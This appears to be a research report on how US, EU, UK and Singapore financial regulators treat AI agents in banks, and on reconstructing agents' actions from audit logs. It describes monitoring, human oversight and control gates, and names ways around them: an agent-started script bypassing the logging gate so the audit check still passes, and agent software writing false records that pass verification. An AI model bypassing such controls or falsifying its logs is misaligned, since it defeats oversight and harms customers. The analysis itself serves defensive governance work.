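In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026) and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the same text. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. It isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and the OCC says it won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

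The agencies define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into a quantitative estimate. At the invented bank, this covers the credit score that the agent looks up, but the agent is out of scope. The definition excludes fixed rules, so a gate that rejects any limit above $10,000 is out of scope too. But a statistical detector that scores how unusual each limit change looks would probably count as a model. The bank could therefore have official advice on validating the detector but none on validating the agent it monitors.

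Agents are still subject to supervision. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, quotes a footnote in which the agencies tell banks to let their own risk management and governance practices guide the controls on anything the guidance doesn't cover. KPMG (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, notes that supervisors can still criticise weak risk management if they link it to unsafe or unsound practices or a breach of the law. Federal security standards for customer information also require each bank to consider access controls, dual control, separation of duties and monitoring for attacks, and to adopt the measures that suit its risks.

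Suppose the hypothetical bank's agent set limits too high for 1,200 customers and the bank had no usable record of why. An examiner couldn't cite the model-risk guidance, but could argue that running the agent without records was unsafe. The bank would learn what standard applied only through that dispute with the examiner.

### What OCC examiners may look for

The OCC filled part of the gap in November, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", now the US government's term for AI. Despite its name, the framework covers ordinary agents that handle payments, credit decisions and customer service.

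In its framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions might therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts. This is close to the distinction between write and read-only access, although the OCC looks at consequences rather than permissions alone.

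According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework includes records detailed enough to reconstruct significant AI actions, along with ways to suspend an agent and reverse its actions. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds real-time monitoring. This monitoring should look for rare but harmful events as well as average performance, because an agent that applies 99.9% of limits correctly can still make a disastrous payment.

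The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A person "in the loop" reviews and approves an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches the agent and has the authority and practical ability to step in. According to Morrison Foerster, the choice between them can depend on an action's consequences, how reversible it is, how much autonomy the agent has and how many actions it takes. On that basis, a wire transfer would need approval beforehand, while a card freeze might need only someone watching who can lift it.

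Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) also fits the check-first position, as it describes how a bank may write down an agent's purpose in testable terms before deployment. For example, "may raise ordinary card limits to at most $10,000" is testable, whereas "supports credit operations" isn't. If the agent gave a wealthy customer a $12,000 limit, an examiner could treat this as a control failure even if the customer could easily afford it. GOLDAi's submission to the Financial Stability Board made much the same argument about authority.

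There is less support for staging. Mayer Brown reports that a use approved for internal research may need more review before it affects customers or decisions. The OCC also sorts uses into four illustrative tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) says the top tier includes real-time credit decisions and the second includes AI-assisted underwriting. The invented agent would probably be in the top tier if it set limits itself and in the second if it only advised an analyst. But National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that the tiers don't have fixed controls, so moving up a tier doesn't automatically require the bank to add an observer or a gate.

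The framework is optional for banks. The OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, sets no new requirements and doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. An examiner can use the framework to ask about the agent's records but can't fault the bank just for departing from it.

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) also reported in June that examiners were asking about AI. By October their questions had become more specific, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in Khaleej Times. Two people told Reuters that the three agencies wanted to know what limits banks put on agents, who monitors and approves their actions, and whether banks could audit their decisions. The agencies also asked how banks would shut an agent down. A bank that can't answer these questions has a practical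 reason to build an observer, even though no rule requires one.

The FDIC seems wary of demanding too much too early. In a request for comments on its technology examinations, reported in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, it said banks may need room to pilot and test new tools before fully integrating them into critical systems. It also asked how examiners could tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments. This is similar to the thinking behind the staged approach, but the FDIC hasn't proposed any stages.

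### Raising a limit and refusing one

US consumer law sets more specific duties than the guidance on agents does. Under Regulation Z, which implements federal law on credit cards, a bank may not raise a customer's limit unless it considers whether she can make the required minimum payments. The rule long predates language models, but it covers the change that the hypothetical agent makes. If the agent raises her limit without checking her finances, the bank breaks the rule at that moment, and logging the change does not undo the breach.

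Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's rules against discrimination in lending, requires a bank to explain why it refused a customer's application for a higher credit limit. The bank normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify her, and it must either give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be the main ones the bank actually had, and saying that she didn't meet its internal standards isn't enough.

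Suppose the lending policy requires an income of $50,000 for an $8,000 limit. The agent refuses a customer's request and writes to her that her income is too low. Three different histories could lie behind that message:

- She earns $45,000, so the reason is accurate.
- She earns $60,000, but the policy also excludes anyone who missed a payment in the last three months, and she did. The refusal was correct under the policy, but the reason is false.
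- She earns $60,000 and the agent misread her payslip as $40,000. The message names the factor that the agent used, but the agent had the wrong figure.

A language model could write the same fluent explanation in all three cases. It generates that explanation like any other text, so the explanation need not match what caused the refusal. The bank would be safer if fixed rules outside the model decided whether she qualified, and if the software saved the rule she failed, the figures it used and the policy version. The bank could then write its notice from that record. This fixes the second case, but it fixes the third only if the bank also checks the income figure against another source, or if the notice includes the figure and she spots the mistake.

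If the model instead weighs the whole file and reaches its own judgement, the bank may be unable to identify the main reasons. This is a good reason not to let the model decide refusals at all. The OCC seems aware of the problem. According to Legal 500, one factor in its method for sorting uses into tiers is whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for these notices.

A refusal leaves the limit at $3,000, so the card system's change log does not record it. The bank therefore needs a record of each decision as well as the log. Regulation B requires the bank to keep the application, the information it used to decide and the notice for 25 months after telling a consumer the result.

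The record should also include partial offers and the customer's replies. If a customer asks for $8,000 and accepts the bank's offer of $5,000, the bank generally doesn't have to treat her request as refused. If she neither accepts nor uses the offer, the bank has to send her reasons within 90 days of making it. If an agent made the offer in a chat and didn't save her reply, the bank would be unsure whether it had to send reasons.

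These duties don't depend on write access. If a read-only agent gives an analyst a misleading summary and the analyst refuses the credit request, the bank still owes the customer the actual reasons. Regulation B is therefore a reason to keep good records of every credit decision. It doesn't specify who must produce them, so an accurate trace from the agent's own software could be enough.

### Brokers' agents and their records

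Many banks also own brokers, which the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates. FINRA's annual oversight report (2025) has a separate section on generative AI. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) says that this was FINRA's first annual oversight report to discuss the risks of AI agents. According to a summary by Deschamps Marquis, a lawyer at Borden Ladner Gervais, those risks include agents acting beyond what the user intended and accidentally disclosing sensitive information. FINRA encouraged firms to develop supervision designed for agents.

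FINRA's 2026 oversight report creates no new rules, but FINRA's examinations that year would follow its themes, according to GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk, & Market Integrity*. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) says that FINRA was still inviting firms in January to describe how they were approaching agents.

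Brokers do have a binding rule on record integrity. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, lists records that brokers must keep. A broker that keeps them electronically must either store them in a form that nobody can overwrite or keep a time-stamped trail of every change that lets someone recreate the original. This is the nearest US equivalent to requiring a tamper-evident log. But it covers only the records on the SEC's list, such as orders and business communications, so a broker wouldn't necessarily have to protect every line of an agent's trace this way.

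### The Market Access Rule and Knight Capital

The closest precedent for making controls a condition of write access comes from stock trading. The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. According to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, republished by Mondaq, these brokers must have controls for mistaken and duplicate orders, and for orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits.

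The rule also requires the broker, with narrow exceptions, to have direct and exclusive control of these safeguards, so it can't leave them to the customer whose orders they check. The broker's surveillance staff must get immediate reports of the resulting trades. The rule has no exemption for orders that come from a language model, so a broker that let an agent trade would need both the safeguards and the reports from the first order.

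The 2012 failure at Knight Capital, a large US broker, shows what happens when a control gate is missing. The SEC (2013) traced the failure to two mistakes. In 2005, Knight had moved a piece of code in its order router, which broke a function it no longer meant to use but had left in place. In late July 2012, it installed new code incorrectly, and some orders then triggered the broken function. The router no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more.

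On 1 August, the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. According to the SEC's order, quoted by Courthouse News, Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in 74 it had sold short. Knight lost over $460 million.

Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error, but nobody acted on them that day. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, but the SEC said they had given it a chance to find and fix the problem. Knight also had a risk-monitoring tool, but according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the tool had no link to order entry that could automatically stop orders when the firm passed its capital limits.

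Even someone who read a live alert promptly might have needed two minutes to understand it and find the off switch. In that time the router, which averaged about 1,500 orders a second, would have sent another 180,000. This supports the view that fast, costly actions need a control that can block them before they are carried out, as well as monitoring.

The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls at the point just before orders left for the market. One example it gave of such a control was comparing the number of orders leaving the router with the number that had entered it. Brokers often split a customer's order into smaller ones, so more orders normally leave than enter. But Knight's router sent nearly 19,000 orders for every customer order, which even a loose limit would have caught.

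The invented bank could easily copy this control. If customers have made 40 requests today and the agent tries to make a 41st limit change, the gate can hold that change without checking whether anyone deserves a higher limit. The gate needs two counts that the agent can't alter, one from the system that receives requests and one from the card system. This would automate the reconciliation that auditors do afterwards and run it early enough to stop the change.

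Such a comparison wouldn't catch an agent that misread the policy and gave 40 customers the wrong limit, because the numbers would match. Knight's failure produced a large number of repeated orders, which are easier to recognise than a plausible mistake in one customer's file. The case is therefore strong evidence for caps on volume and total exposure, but weaker evidence that gates can catch errors in individual decisions.

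The SEC also criticised how Knight had reviewed its controls. The firm had mostly listed them and checked that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A bank could make the same mistake with an agent if it confirmed that its recorder was running but didn't consider who would stop the agent outside working hours. One lesson in WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* is that firms should have controls to halt a system that behaves abnormally.

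Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its loss, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's reading of the rule. The case was the first under the rule, and the SEC brought it only after the loss.

### EU duties on logs and human oversight

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest operating duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles bear on an agent's records and control:

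- **Article 12** requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its life, including those that help people identify risks and monitor how it works.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system properly. They must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop it.
- **Article 26** applies to organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

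The articles divide duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own agent is both. The Act lets banks keep the logs as part of the documents that financial law already requires.

A system for assessing people's creditworthiness is normally high-risk, so the hypothetical agent would probably qualify. This holds even if it only advised an analyst, because the Act classifies systems by their purpose. Systems for detecting financial fraud are an exception, and making payments isn't on the list of high-risk uses. An agent that only sent wire transfers would therefore not be subject to these duties, even though wires are the hardest of the bank's writes to undo. The OCC's approach addresses this risk better, since National Law Review lists payment agents among the uses that OCC examiners may look at more closely.

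For the systems it covers, Article 12 comes close to the record-first position. A provider has to meet the requirement before putting the system into service, so the system must be able to log before the agent makes its first decision. But the article allows the system to write its own log. Dai and colleagues showed that an agent's software can write false records that still pass verification, so a log that meets Article 12 might not satisfy an auditor who wants independent evidence.

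The EU postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026. *How to Trace an AI-Generated Answer Back to Its Source Data*, a guide from the software vendor PromptQL, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for logging in this group of systems. Systems already in service by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore launch a credit agent before that date and keep it exempt for a time, though few banks are likely to leave an agent's design unchanged for long.

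Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), already imposes many similar requirements. It has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. Its technical standards require firms to log events such as system access and system changes, with more detail where the risk is higher. Firms must protect those logs from tampering and deletion, and be able to detect logging failures. They must also limit shared accounts and be able to identify who did what.

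DORA doesn't mention agents, but an agent works through the same accounts and databases as other users. An EU bank whose agent shares a login with an overnight batch program would struggle to show that it can identify who made a change. DORA is therefore a stronger legal basis for an independent record than the AI Act. It also requires firms to test and approve changes to their systems before making them. This would cover launching an agent, but not each limit the agent later sets.

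### Britain, Singapore and the international bodies

UK regulators have mostly relied on existing duties. The Financial Conduct Authority expects firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and it can hold named senior managers responsible for failures in their area. This gives a manager who approves an agent's write access an indirect reason to keep good records, as evidence of having taken reasonable steps. The Bank of England has been more concerned with what happens after a failure. Khaleej Times reported that the Bank and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

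The Monetary Authority of Singapore went further in a November 2025 consultation, which proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover agents. Firms would be expected to list their AI systems, assess how much each one matters, and apply controls in proportion, such as testing, human oversight and monitoring. Such guidelines aren't legally binding in Singapore, but the authority can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's risk.

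The Financial Stability Board, which ran the consultation GOLDAi responded to, can't impose rules on a bank either. It makes recommendations to national authorities. Its October 2025 report on monitoring AI adoption covered how those authorities could track AI use across the financial system, including dependence on a few suppliers. Supervisors could use that kind of monitoring to spot that most banks run their agents on the same model, but it wouldn't show an individual bank what its own agent had done.

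In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organisations should identify agents and authorise what they do. It also covers how to log an agent's actions so that people can verify the log and trace each action to the person who authorised it. NIST's standards are voluntary for banks, but contracts and examiners often refer to them. If NIST settles on a common form for these records, a supervisor could later require it instead of creating its own.

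### What the rules favour and what would settle the dispute

A bank has quite different duties depending on what its agent does. For each action, the table lists the most specific binding US duty and whether the AI Act's logging duty will cover an agent that performs only that action.

| Agent's action | Specific US duty | AI Act logging from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Raises a card limit | Consider ability to pay first | Yes, if the agent assesses creditworthiness |
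| Refuses an increase | Give the actual reasons | Yes, if the agent assesses creditworthiness |
| Freezes a card over suspected fraud | None about agents or prior monitoring | Probably not |
| Sends a wire transfer | Keep payment details for transfers of $3,000 or more | No |
| Sends an order to a stock exchange | Automatic controls before the order, immediate reports after it | No |

On balance, binding law most strongly supports checking actions before they happen. Regulators have required such checks where a single action can do immediate harm, such as a bad order or an unaffordable credit limit. They also require records, usually so that someone can later prove compliance. Widening permissions in stages has the least legal support. It appears only in guidance and consultations, none of which specifies how many cases an agent must handle without error before its permissions are widened.

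None of these rules requires an independent record to be running before an agent gets write access, as the strict form of the record-first position does. DORA comes closest because it requires protected logs of the systems the agent would change, but it doesn't make the agent's permissions depend on those logs. A regulator could still require this under general duties by deciding that a bank can't control an agent safely without such a record.

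The rules also don't specify whether a trace written by the agent's own software is good enough evidence, or whether a second AI can act as the approver under dual control. US banking rules don't set a time limit for responding to an alert about an agent, and Knight's 97 emails show why that omission matters.

A banking version of the SEC's Market Access Rule would settle most of this. It could forbid an agent to change customers' accounts or move their money unless controls outside the agent check every change and a separate system reports each one to staff immediately. It could also require the bank's chief executive to certify the controls every year, as the SEC's rule requires of a broker's chief executive. A bank would then need the controls and the reporting system at the same time, so it would no longer matter which came first.

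If a bank's agent caused a large loss, the regulator could base its enforcement case on the missing gate, as the SEC largely did with Knight, without deciding whether the bank also needed an independent record. A case would be more informative if the agent had harmed nobody but the bank couldn't show what the agent had done. If the OCC penalised that bank for unsafe practice, other banks would have to treat the record as a requirement in its own right. A case under Regulation B could test the agent's trace in a similar way, if the trace were the bank's only evidence of why it refused a customer.

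## Why banks struggle to reconstruct an agent's actions from logs

Suppose a bank's agent refuses a customer's request in March and she complains in September. The bank then has to reconstruct the decision by working out what the agent did, which policy and figures it relied on, and on whose authority it acted. The bank can fail at this even if it kept every log its systems produced, because the logs may not show which entries concern her request, which login belonged to the agent, or which version of the policy applied on the day of the refusal.

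Guda and colleagues give one of the few accounts of this problem from inside a live financial system, describing the identity-check agents they deployed for a US lender. Outsiders can't check their results, but the failures they report are more credible than the successes, since consultants have little reason to invent failures.

### An identity-check system for a credit product

Lenders have to verify applicants' identities under what US banks call Know Your Customer rules. Before it introduced agents, this lender used automated rules and human reviewers to handle about 100 cases a day, and the median case took two to three days. The reviewers worked in several systems and wrote unstructured notes, so even then the lender could reconstruct the reasons for only some decisions.

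In the new system, an orchestrating agent passes each application through four other agents in a fixed order. They verify the identity documents, fetch credit bureau data, check which bank-transfer policy applies and decide whether the applicant needs extra identity checks. The orchestrator then recommends passing, referring or rejecting the applicant, and gives reasons. Because the order is fixed, this system is closer to a workflow than the invented card agent is, and its actions should be easier to reconstruct.

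About four in five cases now finish the same day. The rest go to staff, who complete them within a week, so some applicants may wait longer than the old median. Guda and colleagues say the new records consistently met the lender's documentation requirements in internal reviews, but don't report how many cases the reviewers examined or how often the agents made mistakes.

The four-in-five figure also leaves out people who never got into the system. Two-factor authentication required both a working mobile number and an email address, and about one in nine applicants had only one of them, often because they had lost access to an old email account. The lender considered a separate route for these applicants but decided it would cost more than the product could support. Out of every 100 applicants, about 71 get a same-day result, 18 go to staff and 11 can't proceed, however creditworthy they are.

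Guda and colleagues count this exclusion as one of the deployment's three negative results. It is unclear what the lender owes the excluded applicants, because the 2026 amendments to Regulation B removed the federal test for lending practices that are neutral on paper but have unequal effects, but state laws may still apply. The exclusion also leaves a gap in the records, since these applicants never become cases and an auditor who starts from case numbers won't find them.

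The other two negative results concern the records directly. The lender couldn't match its logs of agents' tool calls to cases, and its agents kept applying a policy that the compliance team had replaced. Internal audit, rather than adversarial testing, found both problems.

### Tool calls without a case number

The lender's tool logs were good enough for debugging, but the entries didn't include the case identifier. So an auditor starting from one applicant's case couldn't reliably find the document retrievals and policy checks behind the outcome.

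The invented bank would have the same trouble if two customers asked for an $8,000 limit at 10:02. The policy tool's log would show two lookups at 10:02, with nothing to connect either one to a customer. Matching entries by time works only when cases rarely overlap, and they often overlap when an agent handles many requests at once.

The lender fixed this by requiring every tool call to include the case number and by logging every response under that number. Internal audit could then use the number to retrieve the whole chain of tool calls for any case. Searches also became faster. If each case produces 20 entries and the bank handles 100 cases a day, the log grows by 730,000 entries a year, but an index of case numbers lets an auditor read only the 20 entries for a given case.

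The fix was expensive because engineers had to change the interface of every existing tool, then test and validate each one again, though Guda and colleagues give no figure for the cost. They conclude that a firm has to design tools for audit before it builds them, and can't make them auditable later by improving its logging. This is useful practical evidence for deciding, before agents start work, what the record must contain.

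### Logins that don't identify the agent

The lender's agents first ran on service accounts with far more access than any of their tasks required. Its identity system was designed for employees with fixed jobs and could not limit an account to one agent's task. Reviewers then found access permissions that nobody could justify, although no agent had misused them.

Excess permissions make reconstruction harder because investigators have more to rule out. Suppose the card agent's account can change addresses as well as limits, and a customer's new card goes to a stranger. Investigators have to check whether the agent, or any other program that uses the account, changed the address. If the account could change only limits, they could rule out the agent at once.

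The remedy is a separate account for each agent, with access only to the tools its task needs. Somebody has to define those permissions and review them whenever the task changes. Guda and colleagues argue that narrow permissions also increase capacity. If a credit bureau accepts 1,000 queries a day, the system can handle 500 cases a day at two queries each, but only 100 at ten queries each. But permission to use a tool doesn't limit how often the agent uses it, so the bank would also need a cap on calls per case.

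When an agent uses an analyst's login to raise a card limit, the card system's log shows that the analyst raised it. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports on a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, of whom 31% said their organisations let agents operate under human identities and 43% said theirs relied on shared service accounts. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

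The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, advises firms to make every meaningful action traceable to the agent, the person or system that started it, the authorisation in force at the time and the environment it ran in. For a credit limit, the log entry might read "limit agent, for analyst 41, under approval 5512, live system". An older card system may have room for only one user name, so the bank would have to change that system or keep the other details in a second log, linked by the case identifier.

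### Decisions spread over several agents

At the lender, one agent retrieved documents, another reasoned about them, and the orchestrator combined the results. A log of each model's output didn't show which document had contributed which factor to the decision. Guda and colleagues found that they had to record the messages between agents and treat them as the main evidence.

Suppose the invented bank divides its work in the same way. The first agent misreads a $60,000 income on a payslip as $40,000, the second correctly applies the policy to $40,000, and the third writes the refusal. The records of the second and third agents look correct, so an investigator has to trace the income figure back to the first agent to find the error.

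Logs often don't show how an action was delegated. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which then calls an outside service. The log contains the second agent's call but not the delegation. Their own gate, Aegis, likewise records the agent that made the call but not the full chain of agents and people behind it. The chain can also cross departments. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure* points out that when a process uses identity, fraud and product data, a failure may not fall within any one application or any one executive's responsibility.

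A bank can keep an agent's work traceable by giving each output an identifier and having each later step list the outputs it used. An investigator can then draw the case as a graph and trace any figure to its source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a research survey, describes such records as an alternative to a flat transcript. The AI research assistant presented in *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) already keeps them for files, logging which files each tool call read and wrote, with a fingerprint of their contents.

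Every agent and tool has to support this scheme, so it is easier to build in from the start. *AgentTrails* (2026) instead infers the links afterwards from ordinary chronological logs, but there is no benchmark yet with known answers for testing these inferences. Even a perfect graph can show only that the second agent received both the payslip and the payment history, not which of them determined its output.

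### Retries and approvals that left no entry

Many traces record the steps an agent completed but leave out the attempts that led to them. The coding agent that Dai and colleagues tested, for example, kept no record of the replies its software rejected. Nian and colleagues say current traces rarely show retries, fallbacks and approvals as distinct phases.

A missing log entry can have several explanations. Suppose the bank requires approval for limits above $5,000, and an auditor finds a $7,000 limit with no approval on record. The agent may have skipped the approval, or an analyst may have approved the change and the entry was lost. The threshold may also have been $10,000 at the time, so the change needed no approval. Nian and colleagues concede that their coverage measure can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

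One proposal is to log an explicit entry when each phase of an agent's task, such as approval, begins and ends. The bank could also log the decision that a phase was unnecessary, such as "approval not required, threshold $10,000". An auditor who found no entry would then know that something was wrong. However, developers have to list the phases in advance, and an agent may take a route that nobody expected. The bank can reduce this risk by having the gate and the approval system write the entries, because they handle the agent's requests whatever route it took.

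### Versions of the model, prompt and policy

In the lender's second record-keeping failure, its agents kept applying the outdated policy while the new version awaited approval. The unnecessary identity checks may have violated US rules against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices.

To find every affected applicant, a lender has to know which version of the policy the agents used in each case and when the new version should have taken effect. This lender's system now records the policy document's identifier, a hash of the version and the time of retrieval. It's hard to tell how much of this the system recorded during the failure, because Guda and colleagues give two accounts of the order of events. In one, the delay in signing off the new version caused the failure. In the other, the lender added the sign-off step and version check afterwards, as the remedy.

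Banks also need to track changes to models and prompts. If engineers changed the card agent's instructions in June, the current prompt won't explain a refusal in March. *K-Dense BYOK* logs the model in effect for each action. A bank should also log hashes of the prompt and policy, and keep the full text of every version, because a hash can verify a document but can't reproduce it.

Keeping old versions of documents in order takes staff time, even though storing them is cheap. In American Banker's panel discussion *Ethics, Attacks and Accountability*, Ken Cluff of the US bank Truist said his team spent more hours revising, refreshing and retiring the content its AI uses than coding. He was describing how the bank gets good answers from its AI, but investigators also need that work done to establish which document was current.

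### Records held by vendors

A single credit decision might involve a model provider, a credit bureau and a company that reads payslips. Each keeps its own log, uses its own reference numbers and deletes records on its own schedule. Suppose the payslip company wrongly returned an income of $40,000, and its log shows that the scan was barely legible. If it deletes its logs after 30 days and the customer complains after 60, the bank can prove which figure it received but not why the figure was wrong.

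Information also gets lost between systems. Nian and colleagues note that people routinely copy agents' outputs into emails, reports and ticketing systems, which strip out the details of how the agents produced them. They also say nobody has yet worked out how several firms, each with part of the evidence, could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the whole record.

A bank can require vendors to log its case identifier and to keep their records for as long as the bank must keep its own. For a credit refusal under Regulation B, that is 25 months. Vendors may charge for this, and a small bank has little bargaining power over a large model provider. The identifier should be a meaningless number, so that it reveals nothing about the customer. The bank should also keep its own copy of each vendor's response.

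*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes linking the evidence for every decision in this way, so that an auditor can see which records are missing. This helps an investigator who knows the payslip company holds entry 6 and can ask for it. Linking won't reveal a missing record that no surviving record refers to.

### What privacy rules let the bank keep

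A complete trace of the card agent's work would contain payslips, account numbers and private messages. Data-protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation require firms to keep no more personal data than they need. A-Team Insight's *The Missing Audit Trail in Agentic Workflows*, an article in the financial technology press, notes that audit trails need masking, access controls and retention rules.

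The lender reduced the problem by never sending raw documents to the model. Software extracted the fields needed for the decision and replaced personal details with tokens. The lender kept the table linking tokens to people inside its controlled systems. The record of the model's input could therefore be fairly complete without identifying anyone. But the model couldn't handle anything that depended on information outside those fields, which accounts for some of the one in five cases that went to staff.

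If a bank deletes a payslip and keeps only its hash, it can later confirm that a copy the customer produces is the same file, but it can't recover her income from the hash. If the bank hashes the income alone, anyone with a computer can work out the figure by hashing all of the roughly 200,000 whole-dollar incomes up to $200,000 and seeing which one matches. To prevent this, the bank would have to combine the figure with a secret key before hashing it.

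### Reruns that give different answers

If the records are incomplete, giving the agent the same request again may not show what it did the first time, though this often works with ordinary software. Yiannis Antoniou, who runs the consultancy Lydatum, told A-Team Insight that a firm can audit a particular run of an agent but has no guarantee that the agent will do the same thing next time. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and the customer's file may have changed since the first run.

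Suppose the bank reruns the March refusal 20 times and gets 14 approvals and 6 refusals. This shows the agent is inconsistent on cases like hers, which the bank needs to know, but it doesn't explain the refusal in March. Twenty refusals would be more reassuring, but they would show only that the chance of a different result was below about 14%, with 95% confidence.

Saving what each model call received and returned lets investigators read the original run, which is better than trying to repeat it. Guda and colleagues' public demonstration software can record a run and play it back without contacting the model. Keeping these records means more storage and more personal data to protect.

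Even a perfect recording doesn't show why the model responded as it did. Antoniou said there was no universal way to establish this, and doubted that a bank could give an explanation certain to hold up in court. A bank can largely avoid the problem for credit refusals by using fixed rules outside the model to make the decision.

### A check that rebuilds each case

Guda and colleagues propose that software should try to reconstruct every case before the system saves its outcome. Their check, which they call Algorithm 5, tests for five conditions:

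- Every entry carries the right case identifier.
- The agents used only the tools they were allowed to use.
- Each policy was approved and in force at the time.
- No unredacted personal data reached the model.
- The log is enough to rebuild the basis for the decision.

Given a case identifier, the check works like this:

1. It fetches all the entries for the case. If there are none, it returns "failed".
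2. It looks for gaps in the entry numbers and for damaged entries. Either means "failed".
3. It links the entries into a chain. If the chain has no policy, it returns "incomplete".
4. If the agents used a model, it looks for proof of redaction. Missing proof or exposed personal data means "failed".
5. It looks for a decision and at least one tool call. If either is missing, it returns "incomplete".
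6. It tries to follow the chain from start to finish, then tests each entry against the five conditions. A problem here also means "incomplete".
7. If nothing has gone wrong, it returns "complete".

Any result other than "complete" sends the case to a person. For instance, if entry 5 of a case is missing, the check stops at the second step, and staff investigate before the customer hears anything.

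The proof shows that the check returns "complete" exactly when all five conditions hold. If they all hold, no test finds a problem, so the check reaches the last step. If any condition fails, its test stops the check earlier. The proof is short because the check tests each condition more or less directly, so the result depends mostly on the assumptions.

The most important assumption is that every tool call and every use of a model goes through the gate, which writes the log. Suppose the card agent handles case 1042 correctly and the gate records entries 1 to 8, including an increase in the card's limit to $8,000. A script the agent has started then calls the card system directly and sets the limit to $12,000. Because this call bypasses the gate, it gets no entry number, so the entries still run from 1 to 8 and the check returns "complete".

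Improving the check would not solve this, because the gate's log is identical whether or not the script ran. The card system's change log shows two changes, and comparing it with the gate's log reveals the extra one. The same comparison can catch an entry that software has filed under the wrong customer, even though the error leaves no gap in either case. So a bank that relies on Algorithm 5 still needs an independent record to establish that the proof applies.

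Guda and colleagues state four further assumptions. The table applies all five to the invented bank and adds a way to test each.

| Assumption | How it could fail | How the bank could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Every call goes through the gate | A script changes a limit directly | Compare the gate's log with the card system's |
| The log has every field the check needs | Entries omit the policy version | Try to reconstruct sample cases |
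| Permissions, policy statuses and redaction are correct | The system lists a superseded policy as current | Compare the policy store with the compliance team's own list |
| Redaction software runs where the data may legally go | A supplier moves it to another country | Check network records and the supplier's hosting arrangements |
| Nobody can alter the log undetected | An administrator rewrites an entry | Compare the log with a fingerprint held elsewhere |

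The lender's outdated policy is an example of the third failure, and the check would probably have returned "complete" for every applicant the policy affected. Guda and colleagues accept that a fully reconstructable case can still be wrong.

Published software generates random cases and tests whether the check agrees with the five conditions. These tests are good evidence that the programmers implemented the check correctly. But the data are synthetic and every case goes through the gate, so the tests can't show how often a real bank's systems bypass it.

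### Evidence from other agents and firms

Nian and colleagues looked for similar weaknesses in six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. They scanned the code with Agent Audit, a program some of them had developed. It produced 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

These findings are only indirect evidence of how many actions an auditor could reconstruct, and Nian and colleagues describe the result as a proxy. A tool that doesn't check its input could let an attacker run commands that corrupt the records, but it could also have excellent logs. Only 134 of the findings were in the program's highest confidence tier, and none of the projects is a bank's system.

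One test of hidden signals in agents' wording shows how much investigators can recover when the logs are gone. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent, but only 22% to 24% after the researchers removed the agents' names. The lower result is hard to interpret. Random guessing would score 17% to 25% if the measure simply counted correct names, but the alternative methods scored 4% or less, which suggests that the measure is stricter than that. The method also recovers only who wrote each passage and in what order, so it can't show whether anyone approved a limit increase.

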